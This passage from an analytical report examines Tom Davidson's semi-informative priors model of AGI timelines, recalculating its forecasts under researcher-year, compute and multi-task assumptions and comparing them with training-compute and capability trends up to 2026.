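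The falling estimate makes the median date much later. From the end of 2020, R would have to grow about 230-million-fold for the chance of AGI to reach one half, compared with 11,700-fold if the chance were known to be 5% per doubling. At 11% a year, growing 230-million-fold would take 185 years and require trillions of researchers. Growth of 11% therefore cannot last long enough to reach the median, at least with human researchers.

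Davidson assumes instead that growth falls to about 4% after 2036. On that path, the formula gives about a 13% chance of AGI by 2050 and 21% by 2100, allowing for R's slow response to the change. These two figures were calculated for this report, but they are close to his published forecast, which also gives weight to calendar years, computing power and the possibility that AGI is impossible. Epoch AI lists that combined forecast as about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, with the probability reaching 10% around 2044 and the median after 2100.

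### How far other inputs move the result

The next table shows Davidson's low, central and high cases for AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. The low figure for a start date of 2000 is a new calculation with the same formula.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per typical year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Yearly growth of AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
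| Result with calendar years | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Result with researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Researcher-years, start date 2000 | 2.4% | 10% | 25% |
| Researcher-years, 0.5 virtual successes | 2.1% | 5.8% | 8.8% |

The first-trial probability affects the forecast most and has the weakest evidence of any input. At 11% growth, raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 increases the forecast from 3.3% to 13%.

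Start dates and virtual successes matter more than they did with calendar years because there are more failures to count. Davidson considers 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. Starting then removes 44 years of failures, which is 109 steps at 11% growth. Using half a virtual success lowers the central result to 5.8%. He takes both possibilities somewhat seriously, finds that their effects roughly cancel, and leaves his central figure at 8%.

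The forecaster must also choose whether to allow for AGI being impossible. A forecaster who gave this a 20% chance in 1956 would raise it to 28% after seeing no AGI by 2020, and the central forecast would fall from 7.9% to 5.7%.

The growth rates also need a closer look, especially the one for a typical field. The next table keeps the first-trial probability at 1/300.

| Yearly growth of AI research | AGI by 2036 if 4.3% is typical | AGI by 2036 if 8.6% is typical |
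|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

(The figures in the right-hand column come from an appendix table that carries the heading 4.3% by mistake. They match the formula only at 8.6%.)

Using researcher-years raises the calendar-year forecast of 4.2% by an amount that depends on the growth rate assumed to be typical. If that rate is 8.6%, the high end of what Bloom and colleagues report for individual fields, the forecast rises by less than one percentage point.

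There is a case for the higher figure. Davidson writes that typical growth should ideally be the average for the research efforts behind his estimate of 1/300, but he uses a national average. He points out that a few large, slow-growing fields could dominate such an average while many small ones grow much faster. If the successes on his list came from young, expanding fields, then 1/300 already reflects fast growth, and treating AI's growth as exceptional would count it twice. The 8% depends on AI having grown unusually fast even for a field with a big goal, and a comparison with the national average cannot establish that.

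### The forecast from the end of 2026

This subsection repeats the calculation for a later year, using Davidson's formula and central inputs. Davidson did not publish these results himself. They assume that nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026 and that research effort grows by 11% a year until then.

By that point there have been 70 years of failure, or 173.5 steps. Ten more years at 11% add 24.8 steps, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

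24.8/(299 + 173.5 + 24.8) ≈ 5.0%.

Calendar years give 2.6%. Davidson's low and high inputs give 1.4% and 9.3% with researcher-years.

Suppose a forecaster expects hiring to speed up, so that the number of researchers grows by 20% a year from 2027. R grows more slowly than that, because at the end of 2026 it already contains 9.6 years of work at current staffing, and the extra researchers add only a little to it at first. R grows by 11.4% in 2027 and reaches 17.5% growth only in 2036. Over the decade it rises fourfold, while the number of researchers rises more than sixfold. This gives 32.8 steps and a 6.5% chance of AGI. Converting 20% directly into steps would give 43.3 steps and an 8.4% chance, which is too high because it assumes that R itself immediately grows by 20% a year.

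| Yearly growth in researcher numbers from 2027 | Rise in R by the end of 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0-fold | 3.5% |
| 4.3% | 2.3-fold | 4.0% |
| 11% | 2.8-fold | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.0-fold | 6.5% |
| 30% | 6.1-fold | 8.3% |

Even if the workforce stopped growing in 2027, the ten-year forecast would fall only from 5.0% to 3.5%, because the existing researchers would still double the total number of researcher-years. Hiring therefore has a fairly small effect on this forecast. A forecast well above 10% from researcher-years alone would require an explosive increase in research effort, a much higher first-trial probability or a much later start date.

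### The long tail

Growth matters far more over centuries. Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off by 2100, because the world's population probably will. After that, R doubles only when the field has matched all the work it had done before.

His calculation, which assumes 4.3% growth until 2100, gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. Trials accumulate very slowly once growth stops. He treats the period up to 2100 as 150 years of effort, which contain 150 steps. By 2100, the total equals about 24 years of work at the final staffing level. Another 1.2 million years at that level multiply the total by roughly 50,000, but this increase contains only 257 more steps. The chance that all the steps fail is 299/(299 + 150 + 257), or 42%, very close to his 41%.

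| Years of effort | No AGI yet, calendar years | No AGI yet, 4.3% growth until 2100 | No AGI yet, 12.9% growth until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| 300 | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 56% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 51% | 32% |
| 1.2 million | 0.02% | 41% | 28% |

(Davidson prints 0.002% for the last calendar-year entry, but the formula gives 0.02%.)

These are probabilities as seen from 1956. After 64 years without AGI, a forecaster using the 4.3% path would see about a 50% chance of waiting more than 1.2 million years.

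This tail arises partly because, with a flat workforce, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of time. Uncertainty about λ also slows the tail's decline, because a long run of failures is strong evidence that the chance per step is tiny. The probability of AGI arriving in the 1.2 million years after 2100 is only 36%, whereas it would be 55% if the chance were known to be 5% per doubling.

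These numbers make more sense as a large probability that no realistic amount of research would produce AGI than as literal forecasts for the year 1,000,000. A forecaster who then sets aside a further 20% for AGI being impossible is counting some of the same doubt twice, though not all of it, because AGI could be possible in principle and still take too much work.

Because of the tail, a forecaster using the percentage rule can give AGI a reasonable-looking chance of arriving by 2036 and still have no median date within human history. The probabilities for particular decades are therefore more informative than a single expected date.

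### What near-term figures leave out

At 11% growth, the model gives a 0.54% chance of AGI in 2021 and a 0.50% chance in 2036, provided it has not arrived earlier. Hardly anyone who had looked at the AI systems of 2020 would have agreed that the first year was slightly more likely than the last. The isolated forecaster cannot tell whether a field has one problem left to solve or has barely begun. Davidson lists near-term predictions that are too high among the weaknesses of his framework.

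He corrects for this by treating years the forecaster can rule out as if they had already passed without AGI. When he rules out AGI up to 2025, his combined forecast for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%.

For researcher-years alone, the same step lowers the forecast from 8.0% to 5.5%. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 equals the trials that remain divided by the sum of β and all the trials from 1956 to 2036. Ruling out some years does not change that sum, so at constant growth, ruling out five of the sixteen years removes exactly five sixteenths of the probability. Davidson's combined forecast falls by more, partly because five more years without AGI shift weight away from the rules that had given AGI the highest chance.

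This also explains why the forecast from the end of 2026 is ten sixteenths of the original 8%. A forecaster who in 2020 had ruled out AGI arriving in those six years would reach the same number as one who waited for them to pass.

But ruling out years can only lower the near-term probability of AGI, and the model has no matching adjustment to raise it for someone who thinks that current systems are close. Even if systems improved greatly between 2020 and 2026, the forecast for the following year would fall slightly, from 0.54% to 0.52%, because the model would only take into account six more years of growth without AGI. It also leaves out expert surveys, which Davidson notes gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his framework did.

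## The case that the chance rises as the field advances

Under the percentage rule, a field that grows at a steady rate has the same true chance of producing AGI each year, and the forecaster's estimate of that chance falls with each year that passes without AGI. Many people would expect the chance to rise instead, because a field with a large workforce and decades of results seems more likely to succeed next year than a handful of pioneers were in 1957. A forecaster can build this expectation into a forecast in several ways, which change the result by very different amounts.

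### Equal chances for every researcher-year

One alternative is to give each researcher-year, rather than each percentage increase, the same unknown chance of producing AGI. As long as the chances are small, a workforce a thousand times larger has about a thousand times the chance of success each year.

If each percentage increase in A has the same chance of reaching AGI, Jones's growth model gives equal chances per researcher-year when φ is exactly 1, because each researcher-year then raises A by the same percentage. Davidson also mentions the alternative assumption that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances. This gives equal chances per researcher-year only if φ is 0, so that each researcher-year adds the same amount to A. If φ is 0.5, A rises with the square of R, and the chance per researcher-year grows in proportion to R.

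Applying Laplace's rule to single researcher-years gives very high forecasts. At 11% growth, the ten years from the end of 2026 add 1.84 times as many researcher-years as the field has done so far. Laplace's one virtual failure is negligible next to such totals, so the chance of AGI in those ten years is 1.84/2.84, or 65%. The same calculation from the end of 2020 gives 81% by 2036. (Davidson reports 71%, which corresponds to growth of about 8% a year.)

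Most of this optimism comes from Laplace's rule, which gives the first researcher-year a 50% chance of success. Davidson supposes there were ten researchers in 1956, who would have finished that first researcher-year in about five weeks. At 11% growth a year, the field would have completed about 76,000 researcher-years by the end of 2020. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that all of them would fail was only 1 in 76,000.

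A lower first-trial probability can bring the forecast down to almost any level. At the outset, a forecaster would have given success a 50% chance within β units of effort. If β equals all the research done by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 48%. If β is ten times that total, the chance is 14%, and if it is a hundred times, 1.8%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how much effort AGI requires relative to the effort so far, which the isolated forecaster cannot know.

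Davidson uses graphs to compare this definition of a trial with the percentage rule and with his logarithmic count, in which a trial is a 1% rise in the number of researchers working in a given year. The figures below are new calculations that assume one virtual success, 11% growth and ten researchers in 1956. Each row uses a first-trial probability that gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first century.

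| One trial | Trials per year | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 | AGI in the 20 years after a century of failure | AGI in the 20 years after 1,000 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Rise by 11% a year | 3.2% | 64% | 88% |
| A 1% rise in the year's researchers | Rise by a fixed amount each year | 5.7% | 8.4% | 3.7% |
| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | Stay constant | 4.2% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

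Giving each researcher-year the same chance of reaching AGI produces the lowest probability of AGI by 2036, but a very high probability a few decades later. Starting from 1956, this model puts half of all the probability between 2056 and 2077, while the model that gives each percentage increase the same chance puts less than 4% there. Davidson rejects the researcher-year definition mainly because it concentrates so much probability in about two decades.

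He also objects that the first definition leaves the forecaster just as hopeful after a thousand years of failure. The estimated chance per researcher-year falls in proportion to 1/R, but in a growing field the number of researcher-years done each year rises in proportion to R, so the yearly chance settles permanently at about 10%. This objection is weaker because a thousand years of 11% growth would multiply the workforce by about 10⁴⁵, which will never happen.

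The absence of AGI so far does not count against the first definition if its starting chance is low enough. The version in the table gave a 99% probability of no AGI by 2020, while the percentage rule gave 82%. The case against the first definition rests on what a forecaster could reasonably have believed in 1956.

None of the three definitions treats growth in the field as evidence, which Davidson lists as a shared drawback. People may be joining AI because earlier research went well. If so, rapid hiring should raise the estimated chance of AGI by more than the extra work alone would justify.

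### AGI as several tasks

Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually every cognitive task. He suggests that developing AGI may therefore involve separate parts, such as vision, language, planning and social skills, or depend on several separate breakthroughs. In that case, the chance of AGI in the field's first years was close to zero, because nobody could have finished all of this work so quickly.

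A crude correction is to choose a later start date. If there was no chance of reaching AGI in the first ten years, the count of failures can begin in 1966, which raises the central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 8.4%. Davidson concedes that the true chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping in 1966.

His fuller answer is what he calls a conjunctive model, in which AGI arrives once researchers have finished several independent tasks, in any order. Each task has its own chance per trial, with its own prior. With one virtual success, the chance of finishing a given task within t trials is t/(β + t), so the chance of finishing all k tasks is

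[t/(β + t)]^k.

To compare models, he adjusts each task's first-trial probability so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years stays at 25%. Each task must then be much easier than AGI as a whole, with a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with two tasks and about 1/17 with ten.

| Independent tasks | AGI within the first 10 years | AGI by 2036, calendar years | AGI by 2036, researcher-years |
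|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 6.6% | 13% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 6.9% | 14% |

(Davidson gives the calendar-year forecasts for one, two and a hundred tasks. The other figures come from applying the formula, and the researcher-year column keeps the chance at 25% within the first hundred 4.3% steps.)

More tasks make early success far less likely, but they raise the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. Because the 100-year chance is kept fixed, any probability removed from the early decades moves to later ones.

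The case of two tasks shows why the increase is modest. With calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/100, each task had a 39% chance of being complete by the end of 2020. Given that at least one is unfinished, there is a 56% chance that exactly one remains and a 44% chance that both do. If one remains, the chance of finishing it by 2036 is 8.9%. If both remain, the chance of finishing both is 0.8%. The weighted average is 5.4%. Finishing the first task raises the true chance roughly elevenfold, but the estimate stays fairly flat for someone who cannot see whether researchers have finished it.

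Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one per trial. The chance of AGI then stays low for longer. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the simple model after about fifty years, and from then on the two agree to within about a factor of two. This is again because the forecaster does not know how many steps remain, and there may be only one.

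This agreement depends on keeping the 100-year chance fixed. If a sceptic starts from a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, divides AGI into 100 tasks, and instead keeps the chance of success within 500 years fixed, the forecast for 2036 falls from 1.5% to about 0.1%. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in this view, since it practically rules out success within a century, but he gives it some weight.

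The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Davidson's report before publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout, so that readers have to dig for them. Readers of Davidson's report have to dig for the 100-year condition. The outline near the start attributes the similar forecasts to the unknown number of finished tasks, and the condition appears only later.

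Knowing how many tasks remain changes the forecast much more than knowing that there are several. Laplace's rule with calendar years gives a 20% chance by 2036. If three independent tasks remain, and people have worked on each since 1956 without success, the chance of finishing all three by then is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.8%.

| Tasks known to remain at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
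|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

The result is the same whether AGI originally consisted of three tasks or a thousand. If researchers had finished 997 of a thousand, most people would take that as a sign that the last three were manageable. The model leaves this out because it treats the tasks as independent, meaning that success at one is no evidence about the difficulty of another. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive.

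The 0.8% also depends on 64 years of failure at each task. If people had worked on the three tasks for only five years, Laplace's rule would give each a 73% chance of being solved by 2036, and all three together a 38% chance. So a list of unsolved problems justifies a very low forecast only if the forecaster can also argue that the problems are unrelated and have remained unsolved despite long effort. Both arguments require the detailed knowledge of AI that Davidson's thought experiment excludes.

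### An upper limit on the effort required

If a forecaster believes that some amount of research would almost certainly be enough to produce AGI, the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises as the field approaches that amount without AGI. Suppose AGI will take at most ten more doublings of R, each equally likely to be the one that produces it. This is a log-uniform distribution, which Cotton-Barratt's argument also uses. The first doubling has a 10% chance of success, and the sixth has a 20% chance if the first five fail.

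The more certain it is that AGI needs at most ten doublings, the more steeply the chance climbs. The next table shows the chance when there is some probability that AGI needs more than ten, and includes the percentage rule for comparison.

| Belief about the effort required | First doubling | Sixth, after five failures | Tenth, after nine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly within ten doublings | 10% | 20% | 100% |
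| 20% chance that it takes more | 8% | 13% | 29% |
| 50% chance that it takes more | 5% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Percentage rule, no limit | 10% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

If the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the limit is wrong, the chance of success less than doubles over the whole range. The chance therefore rises steeply only if the forecaster is almost certain that the limit is right.

Davidson's framework handles such limits badly and responds to them strangely. For the forecaster who is 90% sure that twenty tenfold increases will be enough, it gives the first increase a 31% chance of producing AGI. If the forecaster is 95% sure instead, that chance rises to 49%, although the added confidence concerns only the far end of the range.

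Davidson uses a log-uniform distribution once, for computing power. Its lower end is 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, and its upper end is 10⁴¹, an estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. He sets aside a 20% chance that AGI needs more than the upper figure and gives each of the twenty tenfold increases a 4% chance. By 2020 the largest training runs had passed about 2.7 of these increases. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 15% if the largest run by then costs $100 million and 29% if it costs $100 billion. His usual framework, with the same starting point and a 50% chance of AGI by the upper figure, gives 13% and 22%.

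The world's supply of researchers limits how many researcher-years people will put into AI, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much research AGI requires. A forecaster who confuses the two limits will become more confident that AGI will arrive as the supply of new researchers runs out, when the right conclusion is that it may never arrive.

A forecaster who uses a bell curve can also assume an upper limit without noticing. Suppose someone's best guess is that AGI will take ten more doublings of effort, with a standard deviation of five. The chance that the next doubling produces AGI is about 1.3% at the start, 16% after ten failures and 39% after twenty. Davidson, crediting Fallenstein and Mennen, considers this kind of rise unreasonable for a bell curve over calendar time, because centuries of failure should not make anyone ever more confident of success in the following year. He allows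 that a bell curve over the logarithm of effort, as in this example, could be reasonable for someone with independent reasons to believe in an upper limit.

### Research as a series of independent trials

The most general objection is that research does not consist of independent trials. Researchers build on earlier results, so even a failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed. Davidson answers this objection in his report and, at greater length, in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report.

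Readers have argued online over whether the electric light bulb fits the model. Inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making one, however hard they tried. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy could make electric light, but not a cheap, lasting bulb. Others patented incandescent lamps decades before Thomas Edison. On this account, the chance was zero for most of history, then rose steeply as materials and knowledge of electricity improved. But Edison's own search for a filament resembled a series of trials. His team tested thousands of materials, and could have found a good one much earlier by testing them in a different order.

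Both accounts can be right because they cover different periods. A constant chance describes the search for a filament fairly well, but not the whole history of electric lighting. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because forecasters can't tell which kind of period the field is in.

Davidson, who does not take the trials literally, replies that a forecaster can directly adopt a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires. Suppose AGI has no chance at all until R reaches some fixed level, and then arrives at once. No step has a constant chance in this story. But someone who does not know the level can still use the formula from the previous section, and give a probability of

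12.6/(12.6 + ln(R/R₀))

to the level being higher than R. The forecast for 2036 is still 8%. The figure of 1/300 now means the probability that the required level lies within the first 4.3% step after 1956.

This answers the part of the objection that concerns the story of trials. It also explains how the true chance can be zero for decades and then jump to certainty while a well-informed outsider's estimate slowly falls. The outsider's estimate is based on what they know about where the threshold lies, so it would reflect a rising chance only if they had evidence that the field was getting closer.

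However, the reply leaves the shape of the distribution unsupported. Davidson concedes that nothing motivates his particular family of curves without the trials. In this family, as seen from 1956, each step is less likely than the one before it to contain the required level. With one virtual success, the probability per step has fallen to a quarter of its initial value by the median. The trials explained this decline, since later trials take place only if earlier ones fail, and failure lowers the estimated chance. A forecaster who thinks in terms of thresholds needs another reason to consider the early steps the most likely to contain the required level.

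Davidson argues that the shape of the curve has little effect on the forecast. He expects any reasonable curve to give a probability for 2036 within a factor of two of his own, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about AGI's initial difficulty, how much to update on failure, and future growth. The conjunctive model's forecast is within that range. He also tries a flat curve, in which every calendar year has the same probability as seen from 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it gives 16%, compared with 8.9% in his framework.

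That 16% is wrong because it is the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 as seen from 1956, or 16/100, which ignores the 64 years of failure before 2020. Only 36 of the 100 equally likely years remain, so the correct figure is 16/36, or 44%. With his central value of 1/300, the same correction raises 5.3% to 6.8%, which is still within a factor of two of 4.2%.

A forecast based on researcher-years is more sensitive to the curve's shape, because the field has already covered more of the range. A flat curve with a probability of 1/300 for each 4.3% step gives a 28% chance of AGI by 2036, instead of 8%. If the curve keeps the 25% chance within the first hundred steps, each step has a probability of 1/400 and the forecast is 16%.

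A flat curve has to end somewhere, so it has an upper limit of the kind discussed above. At 11% growth, AGI becomes certain by about 2077 on the curve with 1/300 per step, and by about 2117 on the curve with 1/400. Davidson can reasonably reject both curves, since the isolated forecaster has no grounds for such certainty. But his claim about a factor of two then depends on rejecting them, so it does not show that the choice of curve is unimportant. Among the alternatives without a fixed limit, the conjunctive model with many tasks raises the researcher-year forecast to about 14%. That seems a fair allowance for a chance that rose during the field's early decades.

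A forecaster could average these results, but a single probability hides how far apart they are. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias would both give heads a probability of 1/2, although the first person has much better grounds for it. Davidson conveys some of this uncertainty by publishing low and high estimates of 1% and 18% alongside his combined forecast of 8%.

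## The case for measuring computing power or capability instead

Researcher-years measure how much people have worked on AI, but many in the field think progress has depended more on computing power. On this view, researchers in 2025 got further than researchers in 1985 mainly because they had vastly more of it, so a count that treats their years as equal leaves out the main cause of progress. Davidson cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods able to exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human insight. He also cites an OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of measurements, also attributes AI progress mainly to scale.

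### A trial measured in computation

Davidson's version for computing power keeps the formula and changes the unit. A trial becomes a 1% rise in C, the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He would rather count all the computation used in AI research to date, but that is harder to measure and forecast. The growth model becomes

dA/dt = δ·(dC/dt)·A^φ.

C replaces R, so the growth of C replaces the number of researchers, and the same steps as before give A = k·C^m. Under this rule, a trial takes place only when someone trains a system with more computation than any before it. Improving algorithms without a record-breaking training run adds no trials, even if a thousand researchers do it for a decade.

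To set the chance per trial, Davidson assumes that one doubling of R is as likely to produce AGI as X doublings of C. He estimates X from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth a year, R roughly doubled in that time, which suggests X is about 5.5, though his central calculation uses 5.

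Computation can drive progress even if X is high. Each doubling of C then contributes little, but C has doubled so much more often than R that it can still contribute more overall.

The estimate of X depends heavily on how fast research was growing. Davidson's sources give rates from 3% to 21% a year, which would put X between 18 (at 3%) and 2.8 (at 21%). He also thinks 5.5 may be too low, because it leaves out researchers' other contributions, such as new architectures.

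He assumes that the largest run in 1956 used as much computation as one dollar could buy. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training its language model GPT-3. C had therefore grown by 17.7 orders of magnitude. At X = 5, this growth is equivalent to 193 of the 4.3% steps used for researcher-years, compared with the 159 steps that researcher-years had accumulated.

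Davidson assumes that the price will fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest run by then costs $100 million, C grows by a further 3.3 orders of magnitude, or 36.5 steps, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

36.5/(299 + 193.2 + 36.5) ≈ 6.9%.

If it costs $100 billion, C grows by 6.3 orders of magnitude and the chance is about 12%. Davidson's tables, which differ slightly because of rounding, also show how much X matters.

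| Cost of the largest run by 2036 | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| $100 billion | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |

(The online edition of his report heads the table for $100 billion with "$100 million" by mistake. The formula reproduces its figures only at $100 billion.)

At X = 5 and the lower level of spending, the forecast based on computing power is slightly lower than the 8% based on researcher-years, so switching to computing power does not by itself make AGI look closer.

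### Anchors from biology

Davidson's other method bases the chance per trial on amounts of computation in nature. Under his lifetime anchor, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time C equals the computation a human brain performs from birth to age thirty. He puts this at 10²⁴ operations, based on his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would match the brain's performance. His evolutionary anchor puts the 50% point at 10⁴¹ operations, the upper end of the log-uniform distribution described earlier.

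Like that distribution, the evolutionary anchor counts failures only from 10²¹ operations. Davidson starts there because he thinks the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that developers will have to run it for about two weeks to find its faults.

| Source of the chance per trial | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
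| Conversion from researcher-years, X = 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform distribution | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

The lifetime anchor requires far less computation than the evolutionary anchor but gives a lower probability of AGI. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, so by 2020 the field had almost reached the lifetime anchor's halfway point without producing AGI. The evolutionary anchor's forecast excludes nearly all of that record.

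Davidson gives both levels of spending equal weight and gets a central estimate of a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 2% to 25%. Allowing for half a virtual success lowers the central estimate to 13%, but he keeps 15% in his summary. The two methods that count from 1956 average about 11%, and the two that start at 10²¹ operations average about 20%. Much of the gap between 15% for computing power and 8% for researcher-years therefore comes from the later start of the second two methods.

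He does not literally believe the biological hypotheses. He concedes that they depart somewhat from the spirit of his thought experiment and that the ImageNet estimate of X is not strictly allowed in it.

### Growth since 2020

Davidson considered a $100 million training run by 2036 a conservative assumption, but developers passed that figure within five years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and $490 million to train. With Grok 4, training compute (C) had grown about 1,700-fold since GPT-3, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. The conservative path allowed for growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036.

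At X = 5, that growth is worth 35 steps. Research growing by 11% a year produces 12.4 steps in five years, so the compute measure advanced about 2.8 times as fast. At X = 10 it advanced 1.4 times as fast, and the two measures would have advanced equally fast only if X were about 14.

The absence of AGI after all this growth is weak evidence against the compute rule. At X = 5, the rule implied only a 6.7% chance that AGI would arrive during those 35 steps. Grok 4 exceeded the lifetime anchor's halfway point 500-fold, but even that anchor implied a 47% chance that a run of that size would not be enough.

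Newer estimates of the largest training run are scarce. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's as the largest known. It also reported that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, the largest run would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by then. Either no developer had used more computation than Grok 4's run in over a year, or some had trained larger models without publishing the details.

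When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, several developers had published too little for it to estimate the computation directly. It inferred the computation from the models' performance instead, so its compute estimates for those models are partly measures of capability.

The new calculations in the following table extend Davidson's calculation from the end of 2026. They use X = 5, treat Grok 4 as the largest run so far, and assume that computation per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023.

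| Largest training run by the end of 2036 | Rise in C | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the same as Grok 4 | 54-fold | 3.5% |
| Costs $100 billion | 11,000-fold | 7.7% |
| Grows fivefold every year | 10-million-fold | 13% |

Researcher-years give 5.0% for the same decade. The last row is unrealistic because the final run would cost about $90 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. Growth could slow much sooner. Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth since 2018 had come from longer training runs, and warned that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't respond by using more chips.

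The largest training run also does not necessarily produce the best system. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4 scores 147.4 and OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier, scores 148.8, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

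Counting all research computation, as Davidson would prefer, might avoid this problem. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computation for experiments and abandoned models as for final training runs. It has also begun to estimate how much computation five leading developers use for research, training and serving users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

Chip sales are a rougher measure of the total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If research computation grew at that rate, it would add 4.4 steps a year at X = 5, compared with 7.6 for fivefold growth and 2.5 for 11% growth in research. Using the chip-sales rate instead of fivefold growth would therefore remove more than half of the compute measure's lead over researcher-years.

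### Measuring capability directly

If neither researchers nor computation reliably tracks the quality of AI systems, a forecaster could measure the systems themselves. Davidson accepts this in principle, writing that his framework is often not useful when people know what fraction of the way to a goal they have come, because they can then extrapolate their rate of progress. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which has risen steadily enough to forecast when it will pass a given threshold.

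The Epoch Capabilities Index is one candidate for such a measure. Its highest score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. A count of researcher-years alone would not have shown a forecaster that reasoning models had arrived.

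METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete scale called the time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

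Neither trend yields a date for AGI, because there is no agreed score or horizon at which a system would count as AGI. Disagreement about the length of the horizon alone would not matter much. At a doubling time of 89 days, requiring a horizon ten times longer delays the date by only ten months. At the 196-day doubling time that METR measured over the whole period since 2019, the delay is 21 months.

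It is harder to say whether success on tests of this kind would amount to AGI. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which is a small part of what Davidson's definition covers, and a score on a capability index leaves out his condition on cost. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

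Forecasts can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from the same survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

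Tests also wear out. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test can no longer tell them apart. Some models have also seen test questions in their training data. An index that combines many tests can outlast any one of them, but only if people keep writing harder ones. The review recommends following several imperfect indicators, including time horizons, rather than looking for a single definitive one. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

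### What researcher-years still offer

Forecasters can count researcher-years back to 1956, which is an advantage over capability scores, because no modern test gives a useful score for the programs of the 1960s. A forecaster who gave each point on a capability index an equal chance of producing AGI would not know how many points the field had already gained without success.

This advantage is much smaller when the alternative is computing power. Epoch AI's database includes AI systems going back to 1950. Davidson guesses that the first run cost one dollar, but starting from $10 or $100 instead raises his forecast for 2036 by only about one or two percentage points. The early researcher numbers are also guesses.

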